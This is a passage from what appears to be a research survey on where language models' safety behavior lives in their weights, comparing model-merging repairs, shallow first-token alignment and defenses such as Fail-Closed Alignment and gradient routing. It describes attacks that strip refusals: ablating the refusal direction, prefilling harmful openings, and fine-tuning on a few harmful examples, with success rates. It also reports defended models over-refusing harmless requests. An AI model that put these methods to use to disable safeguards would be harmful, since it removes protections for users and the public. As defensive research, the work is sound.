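Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on code, on mathematics and on instructions in three languages, then added half the safety vector to each resulting model. Averaged over three sets of harmful questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percent for the models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent for the fully fine-tuned models. Task scores fell by about 2.4 percent on average for LoRA and 0.5 percent for full fine-tuning. The 5.1 percent figure also depends on DARE, which deletes a random 30 percent of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest.

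The vector, made from English questions, was less effective in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, adding it reduced the LoRA models' share of harmful answers from 53.6 to 27.4 percent, still above the original chat model's 10.2 percent.

These results show that the vector is useful, but they don't confirm the formula. Any weight change that makes refusals more likely would lower the scores, even if fine-tuning had damaged safety along quite different directions. Projecting each fine-tuning update onto s would test the formula more directly, because it would measure λ. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting a safety vector can remove safety.

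### Adding back only some directions

Adding a safety vector δ can also damage a model's other abilities. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by adding only the part of δ that lies in a low-rank subspace. It runs a version of Wei and colleagues' ActSVD on 128 harmful requests and the aligned model's refusals, and keeps the leading directions U of each layer's outputs. It then adds UUᵀδ to the damaged model, with extra weight on the largest directions.

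The number of directions the method keeps varies by matrix. Each direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the outputs' energy and contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to a total called the singular value entropy. The method keeps enough directions to exceed a set share of that total. For example, if four directions account for 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent of the energy, they contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375 to the entropy, using base-2 logarithms. The first three account for 87.5 percent of the energy but only 79 percent of the entropy, so an 80 percent threshold would keep three directions if applied to energy but keeps all four when applied to entropy.

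The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which Zhou, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data about jailbreaks, then added only the low-rank part of the resulting weight change to the original model.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 81% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned on jailbreak data | 98% | 92% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
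| Original plus low-rank part | 98% | 92% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The low-rank part kept the whole gain in safety and caused none of the damage. But the full change probably didn't destroy the model's ability to reason, since mathematics scores fell only from 82.8 to 81.0 and general knowledge scores stayed the same. The discarded part may have mostly changed the style or format of answers, which is easier to separate from safety than reasoning would be.

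The term "low-rank" also overstates how small these subspaces are. With the entropy threshold at 90 percent, two attention matrices in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they kept, so at least one kept more than 30 percent. A random subspace of the same rank would be a useful control, because a large subspace can contain much of a safety vector without being specific to safety.

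The paper offers a proof that the safety vector shares a subspace with the model's outputs on refusals. The proof assumes that changes suppressing general ability don't affect safety and so won't be among the main directions of those outputs. This doesn't follow, because singular value decomposition ranks directions by size, regardless of their effect.

In the main comparison, the researchers mixed harmful examples into fine-tuning data for classifying questions by topic. The resulting Llama model classified 63 percent of questions correctly and refused 4 percent of harmful requests. LSSF raised accuracy to 64 percent and refusals to 100 percent, while RESTA lowered accuracy to 25 percent and raised refusals to 33 percent. But the researchers added RESTA's vector at full strength, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which may explain much of RESTA's loss of accuracy. The two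 methods performed almost equally on a news classification task with Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Dilution without interference

RESTA and LSSF add a safety vector to a model. Many merges average the models instead, which can weaken safety even when nothing interferes with it. If one model has the weights θ + s and another has θ + m, their average is

θ + 0.5s + 0.5m.

Suppose the safety change s is (4, 0) and the other model's change m is (0, 3). They are at right angles and change different weights. Averaging them gives (2, 1.5), so the merged model keeps only half of the safety change. If refusing a request required a change of at least 3 in the first weight, the merged model would comply. Averaging in two more models with other skills would reduce the safety change to 1.

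Adding the full vectors gives (4, 3) and avoids the dilution. Averaging also keeps safety at full strength if both models receive the safety change before the skill training. The average of θ + s and θ + s + m is θ + s + 0.5m, which halves the skill change but leaves the safety change intact.

Mixing an aligned model with its own base model isolates the effect of dilution, because the base model adds no skill that could interfere. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell and leveled off near the base model's, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, but mixing the weights doesn't guarantee this, because behavior doesn't change linearly with the weights.

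Dilution can also protect safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the task. An equal average keeps half of the change from fine-tuning, which helps whenever halving the change removes more of the harm than of the skill. This doesn't require safety to be in any particular part of the weights.

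### Two safety behaviors that don't combine

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks. The two resulting weight changes, or task vectors, were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011.

They merged the models in four ways, giving each model equal importance. Linear merging averages their weights, and SLERP interpolates between them along an arc. TIES drops each model's smallest changes and, where the models' changes differ in sign, keeps the sign with the larger total magnitude. DARE-TIES applies DARE before TIES.

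The refusal model had about 29 times as many training examples, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each model. The table shows classification accuracy and the share of jailbreaks refused.

| Model | Accuracy | Refused | Accuracy, matched data | Refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal only | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
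| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the first experiment, refusal survived every merge and classification survived none. Being nearly perpendicular clearly wasn't enough for the two changes to compose.

Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting recognition, but the accuracies don't show that the merged models stopped recognizing harm. The merged models scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing among four levels, probably because they refused or replied in some other form instead of giving a label. Earlier probing experiments found that a model can represent harmfulness without reporting it.

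The researchers attribute the imbalance to the size of the changes. In every layer, the refusal change was 4 to 5 times as long as the classification change, so it makes up about 95 percent of the energy (squared length) in an equal average. TIES is designed to favor large changes, and it kept the refusal model's sign in 73.5 percent of the sign conflicts.

This explanation fits TIES better than linear averaging, which halves both changes whatever their size. Half of the refusal change may have been enough to cause refusals, while half of the classification change was too little to produce labels. Alternatively, the model may have refused inputs it could otherwise have labeled. Adding half of the classification change to the original model, with no refusal change, would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy still collapsed, halving the classification change would be enough to explain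 the result.

Matching the amount of data cut the number of large refusal changes about fortyfold. Classification accuracy under linear merging fell slightly instead of recovering, which suggests that the size of the changes was not the main problem. Only DARE-TIES improved accuracy, but the merged model refused 29.2 percent of jailbreaks, about the same as the original Gemma at 28.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the control is confounded, because the refusal model trained on less data was weaker at refusing even before merging. The control therefore reduced both the size of the changes and the strength of the behavior.

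The control fits dilution. At half strength, the original refusal change kept 88 percent of its gain over the original Gemma, while the change from matched data kept 62 percent. A change that is larger than necessary can lose half its length with little effect on behavior. Rescaling the two original changes to equal length before merging would test this more cleanly, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that to future work. They tested one small model and one pair of behaviors.

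### Merging skills into aligned models

Merging can also make a model less safe when one of the models being merged is unsafe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. To prevent this, they generate synthetic data about safety and each skill, then use it to guide the merge. This can work even if safety has no separate region in the weights, because it optimizes the merged model's behavior directly.

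Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced a more controlled test, SkillSafe-Bench, in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They used two task vectors for each of three aligned models, one from training on mathematics and one from a public version of the model with the refusal direction removed. Adding each vector separately, with four merging methods at five strengths, produced 120 merged models. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both classified the answer as harmful.

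Before merging, the attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests was 20 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, 17 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 48 percent for Mistral 7B. Adding a mathematics vector raised Mistral's rate to about 65 percent. It lowered the measured rates for the other two models, to averages as low as 9 percent for Qwen and 7 percent for Llama, but most of that drop was a scoring artifact, largely from requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

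The refusal-removed vector raised attack success in all three models, to between 54 and 65 percent at full strength. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the vector and starting model mattered much more than the method.

Tests with plain requests also miss weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Ma, Shi and colleagues gave some models 50 harmful requests disguised with known framings, such as fiction and false authority. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded before and after adding mathematics.

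| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Disguised, before | Disguised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

A low score on plain requests is poor evidence that a merged model is safe. Gemma looked the safest on plain requests but answered 60 percent of the disguised ones. Phi looked less safe than Gemma but was far more robust. The ranking of Qwen 7B and Llama also held under an automated search for text that breaks refusals and under attacks written by another model.

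But the merge usually didn't cause the weakness. Qwen 7B and Gemma were about as easy to attack before they received the mathematics vector. Qwen 14B may be an exception, but with only 50 requests, its 16-point increase could be partly chance.

### Projecting task vectors away from a safety subspace

Ma, Shi and colleagues also tested whether they could use geometry to predict which vectors will harm safety. They subtracted the weights of each refusal-removed model from those of the original and took the leading directions of the difference as a safety subspace. Removing one of these directions from each layer of Qwen raised attack success from 20 to 64 percent, while mathematics and knowledge scores fell by only a point. This is evidence that the subspace is necessary for safety and specific to it, at least for plain requests.

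They then measured the share of each task vector's energy that lay inside the subspace. In Qwen, the share was about 0.1 percent for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law. If the subspace has eight directions, as in the main repair experiments, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have a share of about 0.2 percent, so the skill vectors overlap with the subspace no more than expected by chance. The refusal-removed vector's share was 99 percent, largely because the subspace came from the same kind of edit.

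Mistral's mathematics vector also had only about 0.1 percent of its energy in the safety subspace, but adding it to the model raised attack success by about 17 points. Separation from the subspace therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will preserve safety.

SubSafe-Merge, the paper's proposed fix, uses the same kind of projection as SaLoRA to remove the part of a task vector inside the subspace before adding the rest. When the researchers merged in the refusal-removed vector, the projection lowered attack success on plain requests from 46 to 18 percent in Qwen, 31 to 18 percent in Llama and 59 to 48 percent in Mistral. These figures are close to the models' original rates, and mathematics scores hardly changed.

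The repair was much less effective for models that had lost their refusals in other ways. The table shows the results of merging four vectors into Qwen, which originally had an attack success rate of about 20 percent.

| Source of the vector | Energy in the subspace | Attack success after merging | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of refusal removal | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Another refusal-removal recipe | 32% | 62% | 42% |
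| General instruction training | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |

The last vector did as much damage as the first, although it lay almost entirely outside the subspace. Among six public models with weakened refusals, overlap with the subspace also poorly predicted how many harmful requests a model answered. A subspace estimated from one way of removing refusals therefore misses other weight changes that have the same effect.

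Projection also can't repair a weakness that the model had before the merge. Disguised requests had a 76 percent attack success rate on both the repaired Qwen model and the original.

### Merging by neuron

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that safety and skills depend on partly different weights, which it calls neurons. For safety and for each skill, the method scores every weight with SNIP on examples of that task and selects those that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. It then leaves out any weight selected for more than one task, so the merged model keeps the base model's value there.

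The results for Mistral 7B suggest that the important weights overlap substantially, because leaving out the shared ones made the model noticeably worse. The table shows attack success and accuracy on two mathematics tests.

| Model | Attack success | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 54.8% | 50.2% | 9.7% |
| Mathematics model | 46.0% | 75.4% | 27.3% |
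| Merged, with shared weights | 63.0% | 72.9% | 23.2% |
| Merged, without shared weights | 16.0% | 50.3% | 14.2% |

Leaving out the shared weights cut attack success by 47 points, but the merged model lost nearly all of the specialist's advantage over the instruction model in school mathematics and about three quarters of it on the harder test. The merged model also refused far more often than either parent, so the method did not simply preserve existing safety. It may have weakened the model's tendency to follow instructions of any kind.

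Llama 3 8B fits the same pattern. The instruction model scored 81 percent on school mathematics and the specialist 79 percent, but the model merged with LED-Merging scored 50 percent. Its attack success rate was 21.0 percent, close to the instruction model's 21.5. Adding the vectors without selection gave 26.5 percent attack success and 55 percent accuracy, so LED-Merging modestly improved safety but made the model modestly worse at mathematics.

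The choice of weights does matter. In Mistral, selecting weights at random or with Wanda scores damaged the merged model's ability to follow instructions, while selecting them with SNIP scores did not. But Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that the top 20 percent of weights for safety overlapped substantially with those for mathematics or code in most layers of Llama 3, especially in attention. Their method is therefore better evidence that safety and other abilities conflict in shared weights than that safety has a separate set of weights.

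### Merging by layer

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) train one LoRA adapter on a task and another on refusals. They then check each layer of the task adapter and replace the updates in layers that seem to have drifted from safety with a weighted average of the two adapters' updates. The method assumes that fine-tuning damages safety in identifiable layers.

For each layer, V is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. The test measures the cosine similarity between the task update ΔW and its projection, which is VVᵀΔW up to a scale factor. The layer is merged if the similarity is below a threshold of about 0.7. The table shows three of the results after training on school mathematics. Its harmful-answer figures give the share of answers to one set of harmful requests that a judge model flagged.

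| Model | Harmful answers: original, fine-tuned, SafeMERGE | Accuracy: original, fine-tuned, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0%, 27.8%, 7.5% | 22.7%, 27.4%, 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3%, 28.3%, 8.8% | 73.8%, 78.2%, 78.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2%, 25.3%, 8.2% | 58.4%, 70.1%, 72.9% |

These results are better than LED-Merging's because the models kept their mathematical skill and recovered most or all of their safety. It does seem possible to combine the two here, although Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct requests and no jailbreaks. The method merged 28 or 29 adapter layers in the Llama models and 34 in the Qwen models. These "layers" must be individual matrices, because Qwen 2 7B has only 28 transformer layers.

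In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, the merged models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, so the refusal adapter added more safety than fine-tuning had removed. Merging other layers might have had the same effect. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much the choice matters. The closest comparison in the paper selects layers by the distance between weights instead of the cosine. In Llama 3.1, this gave 17.4 percent harmful answers and an accuracy of only 42.1 percent. This shows that a bad selection rule can do damage, but not that the cosine rule finds the layers where safety failed.

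The test can't distinguish an update that reverses alignment training from one that repeats it, because replacing ΔW with −ΔW leaves the cosine unchanged. Safe LoRA has the same problem. This is a reason to doubt Djuhera and colleagues' claim that the test flags updates opposed to the safety direction as well as those perpendicular to it.

Ma, Shi and colleagues compared SubSafe-Merge with a version of SafeMERGE that uses nearly the opposite rule from the original. The original repairs layers whose updates lie largely outside the alignment subspace, while this version deletes a layer's whole update when too much of it lies inside their safety subspace. When they merged the refusal-removed vector into Qwen, this version deleted 57 of 339 layer updates and brought attack success on plain requests to about 17 percent, almost the same as SubSafe-Merge. The two SafeMERGE rules don't contradict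 each other, because they use different subspaces and dealt with different kinds of damage. But either one can reduce harmful answers by removing or outweighing a damaging update, wherever the model's original safety behavior comes from.

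## Whether concentration makes safety easier to destroy

If safety behavior depends on a small part of a model, it seems natural to conclude that the model's safety is fragile. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A small part of the model is necessary for refusal.
2. Someone who has the weights can find that part.
3. Removing it spares most of the model's utility.
4. Removing it is easier than the other ways of stopping refusals.

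If all four are true, concentration makes safety easier to destroy than it would be if it were spread through the network.

### Comparing removal with retraining

There is fairly good evidence that a small part of the model's weights is necessary for refusing plain requests, that researchers can find this part, and that removing it preserves most of the model's utility. Li and colleagues found that different datasets lead to different safety regions, but this offers little protection because an attacker needs only one region that works.

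The claim that removal is easier than the alternatives is much weaker. Wei and colleagues write that their work does not significantly reduce the resources needed to get past a model's safeguards, because fine-tuning already takes relatively few. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. They did not need to know which weights were responsible for refusing. The training examples don't have to be harmful. In Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, fine-tuning on ten ordinary instructions stopped about half of the refusals.

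Anyone with the access to delete a model's weights can also retrain them, so safety behavior could be removed even if it weren't concentrated. Concentration can make this easier, because removing a refusal direction takes no training and no examples of harmful answers. That might matter for models so large that few people can afford to fine-tune them. For a model with 7 billion weights, six training steps already take so little compute that the saving hardly matters.

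The argument also depends on comparing models with concentrated refusals to models with widely spread ones, which deletion experiments don't do. If a few training steps would remove widely spread refusals just as quickly, concentration isn't what makes safety fragile.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues explain the fragility differently. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer and leaves the rest much as it was, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

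The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, so the answer has a probability of 0.63. If training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 and doesn't change the other, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But anyone who can supply the opening still gets the rest with a probability of 0.9.

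Safety training can get most of its benefit by teaching a model to open with a refusal, because the base model has already learned from the many refusals in its training data how they continue. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of harmful requests. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of them, but only 2.1 percent when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

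Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Supplying the chat model with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate to 42.1 percent, and supplying 40 raised it to 57.0 percent.

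They suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example answers don't start giving bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the alignment of current models shallow, and proposes replacing the fixed refusal opening with an explicit assessment of the request. But "shallow" describes what models write better than what they represent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. Activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was clearer the deeper into the answer the tokens were. Safety training may also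 affect more than the opening, since Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation became easier to separate during preference training.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Shallowness is about positions in the output, while concentration is about parts of the network. Suppressing one opening word could involve every weight in the model, and suppressing whole answers could involve only a few. Wei and colleagues' search worked about equally well on whole refusals and on their opening words alone, which is some evidence that shallowness and concentration go together in practice.

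*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would connect them. When a model learns to begin an answer with a particular token, training pushes its final activations in the direction of that token's vector plus a term that depends on what the model already predicts. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for nearly every harmful request in the same direction.

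Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For a table recording which token opens each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that open with the most common token. It is 1.25 if 80 percent of refusals open with the same token, and 16 if refusals are split evenly among 16 opening tokens.

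To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different tokens that opened the refusals from 1 to 16, and compared the models at similar refusal rates. More varied openings gave activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction then undid fewer refusals. The test used one small model and removed only a single direction, so removing several might have undone more refusals. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense, but the result suggests that shallow training is one cause of concentrated refusals, in which case the explanations support each other more than they compete.

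### Accidental damage

An attacker tries to find the weights that safety depends on. The fragility argument applies differently to compression and harmless fine-tuning, which damage a model without targeting those weights.

Deleting a random 10 percent of a model's weights removes about 10 percent of any safety region, large or small, so the effect on safety depends on whether the region still works without that tenth. Wei and colleagues found that this much random pruning noticeably weakened Llama 2's safety, but it also lowered accuracy from 0.58 to below 0.5, so safety doesn't seem to have been especially fragile. When they pruned the weights that mattered least for refusals, accuracy stayed largely stable and resistance to attacks improved slightly.

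Real compression is selective, though. A method that scores weights on ordinary text will give low scores to weights that matter for refusing and little else, and may delete them first. Concentration could therefore make safety easier to destroy, because safety weights that overlapped more with utility would score higher and be somewhat protected. Including refusals in the text used for scoring should reduce the risk. Both points are inferred from how the scores work and would need testing on compressed models.

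The evidence suggests that concentration doesn't explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. Wei and colleagues' models stopped refusing harmful requests even when the safety-related weights were frozen, so changes to those weights can't have been the cause. Springer and colleagues argue that training gradually turns toward directions in which safety is sensitive to change, but that theory is hard to test. Qi and colleagues tried limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer, regardless of which part of the network caused the change.

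Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by

2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the log of the token's original probability minus the log of its current one, and β sets the strictness. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the multiplier falls to 0.02 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens. With β = 0.1, the setting for later tokens, it falls only to 0.89. The table shows attack success for Llama 2 7B Chat, which started at 1.5 percent.

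| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | First tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constraint barely reduced performance on summaries and queries but lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 percent. In Gemma 1.1 7B, training on the three harmless datasets hardly affected refusals even without the constraint, so the problem also depends on the model.

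These results are good evidence that fine-tuning breaks refusals largely by changing how answers begin. They are weaker evidence about the weights, because the constraint acts directly on the behavior that the test measures. The constraint also protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do so, but an attacker with a copy of the weights would leave it out.

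### Training refusal to be harder to remove

If concentration or shallowness makes refusals fragile, developers could try to make them sturdier by changing how they train models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples. Half the time, the training reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. This reduced the success rate of attacks that start the model's reply with five harmful tokens from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. Optimized suffixes still worked 18.4 percent of the time, down from 36.5 percent, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped slightly. The model's refusals held up better after further fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break them.

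*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) targets concentration more directly. The method finds a direction that controls refusal, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time finding a new direction and blocking it along with the earlier ones. A second loss keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

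Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, average attack success fell from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. Coalson and Hong also compared their method with Qi and colleagues' deeper training. The table shows attack success after removing the usual refusal direction, and the share of 50 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model answered. Each cell gives results for the original model, deeper training, and Coalson and Hong's method, in that order.

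| Model | Attack success, direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5%, 1.0%, 1.5% | 72%, 30%, 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0%, 2.0%, 0.0% | 98%, 26%, 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0%, 1.5%, 0.0% | 98%, 40%, 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0%, 42.5%, 0.0% | 100%, 100%, 76% |

Deeper training protected three of the models very well, but they also refused most of the harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, it caused no extra refusals but gave much less protection. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from making models refuse more requests in general. Coalson and Hong's method better balances protection with answering harmless requests, although it also made Llama 2 and the larger Gemma noticeably overcautious.

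In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised attack success only from 0 to 1 percent. When Coalson and Hong blocked only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it to 97 percent. So the model seems to have learned backup ways to refuse, though probably fewer than ten, because the last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests. A direction found by optimization on the finished model still stopped some refusals, with an attack success rate of 17 percent.

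The training also made it harder to delete refusals without losing utility. Coalson and Hong ran a pruning search like Wei and colleagues' on four models. Three of the original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85 percent with less than an 8 percent drop in accuracy. After the training, models lost about 19 percent of their accuracy before attack success passed 85 percent. This is the clearest evidence that whether refusals can be deleted without losing utility depends on how developers train a model.

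Refusal can become less concentrated in a model's activations and still be shallow, meaning that it depends on the opening tokens of the output. After ten rounds of training, Llama 3 8B still refused when ten directions were removed, but supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer still made it comply 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time.

Other methods also have a mix of benefits and drawbacks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on longer refusals that include an overview of the topic and an ethical reason for declining. After this training, three small models still refused 91 to 97 percent of harmful requests when their refusal direction was removed. In two of them, the removal also lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points, so an attacker would get less compliance from a less capable model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) blocks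 the refusal direction at random during training. Blocking it too rarely gives weak protection, and blocking it too often makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Coalson and Hong retested this method on Llama 3 8B, attacks using a direction found by optimization still succeeded 37.5 percent of the time.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to hide the refusal direction. They train the model to reduce

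d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances),

measured along the line between the harmful and harmless averages. If the averages are 7.8 and 2.8 and both variances are 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. Bringing the averages within 1 of each other lowers d to 0.5, and subtracting one average from the other then says little about what separates the two kinds of request. Other losses keep the model's refusals and its harmless answers as they were.

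They compared INSEP with six earlier defenses on eight models, using four kinds of weight edit and prefilled answers as attacks. Their score combines harmfulness with the quality of answers, refusals of harmless requests and general knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier defense and 0.47 for the undefended models. Each earlier defense scored worse than no defense on at least one model. Some of the lowest harm scores came from models that were no longer useful, including one that refused 86 percent of harmless prompts.

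INSEP's own developers ran the comparison, mostly using the rival methods' published settings. The attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data, and none optimized a new direction on the defended model. Refusal could also be hidden from one way of measuring it and still be just as concentrated in some other form.

Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, the attack that matters most for the fragility argument. Protection against one kind of tampering also doesn't seem to carry over to another. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with defenses designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Removing refusals through a single direction still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time against these defenses, compared with 99 percent without a defense. Spreading refusal out makes it harder to remove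 by ablation, but there is little evidence so far that it also protects against harmful fine-tuning.

### Localizing hazardous abilities instead

Localization can help the defender when it applies to a dangerous ability instead of a safeguard. A developer who knows which weights hold a model's virology knowledge can delete them before releasing the model. Knowledge doesn't normally collect in one place, so the developer has to train the model in a way that localizes it.

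*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which parts of the network learn from which data. In the simplest form, each weight has a mask value of 1 or 0, and training on hazardous text multiplies each weight's gradient by its mask. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.2 and 0.4, the step size is 0.5, and only the second weight is set aside for hazardous knowledge, so the masks are 0 and 1. Ordinary training would change the weights by −0.1 and −0.2. With the masks, the first weight does not change and the second still changes by −0.2. After training, the developer deletes the weights that were set aside.

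The paper tested this on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. It directed learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 units in each of the first eight MLP blocks, then removed those units. Even after retraining on virology data, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on a collection of hazardous biology texts and only 0.032 higher on general educational text. The probability the model gives each correct token fell by an average of about 17 percent on the hazardous biology texts and 3 percent on the general text. The removal clearly affected far more than the 20 labeled tokens, but the model was still far from ignorant of hazardous biology.

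*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a version called selective gradient masking and compares it with filtering hazardous text out of the training data. Filters miss some of that text, which can then train the whole model. In tests that removed a language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, masking gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest, and little knowledge from the missed text ended up in the remaining weights. The removed knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning, unlike knowledge suppressed after training. Masking makes training less efficient.

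Later work has made the removable parts more flexible. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains one large core with several small modules, each learning from one labeled kind of data, so the developer can switch modules on or off for different users. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted behavior learned during reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion weights, and to supervised fine-tuning in a model with 32 billion. Earlier uses were on models with at most 5 billion weights.

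Concentration helps attackers when the small part is a safeguard and developers when it is a hazardous ability, because deleting something is easier than rebuilding it. An attacker who deletes a safeguard is left with a capable model that no longer refuses. If a developer deletes a hazardous ability, an attacker has to restore it with suitable data and more training, and the amount needed depends on how much of the ability survives elsewhere in the network. Such remnants probably explain why a little fine-tuning restored much of the harmful behavior that Orgad and colleagues had pruned. Gradient routing is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of the other weights from the start.

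This works only for abilities that a developer can name and label before training, and some hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry. It also depends on keeping the complete model secret, since anyone who steals a copy with the hazardous module still attached gets the hazardous abilities without having to retrain them.
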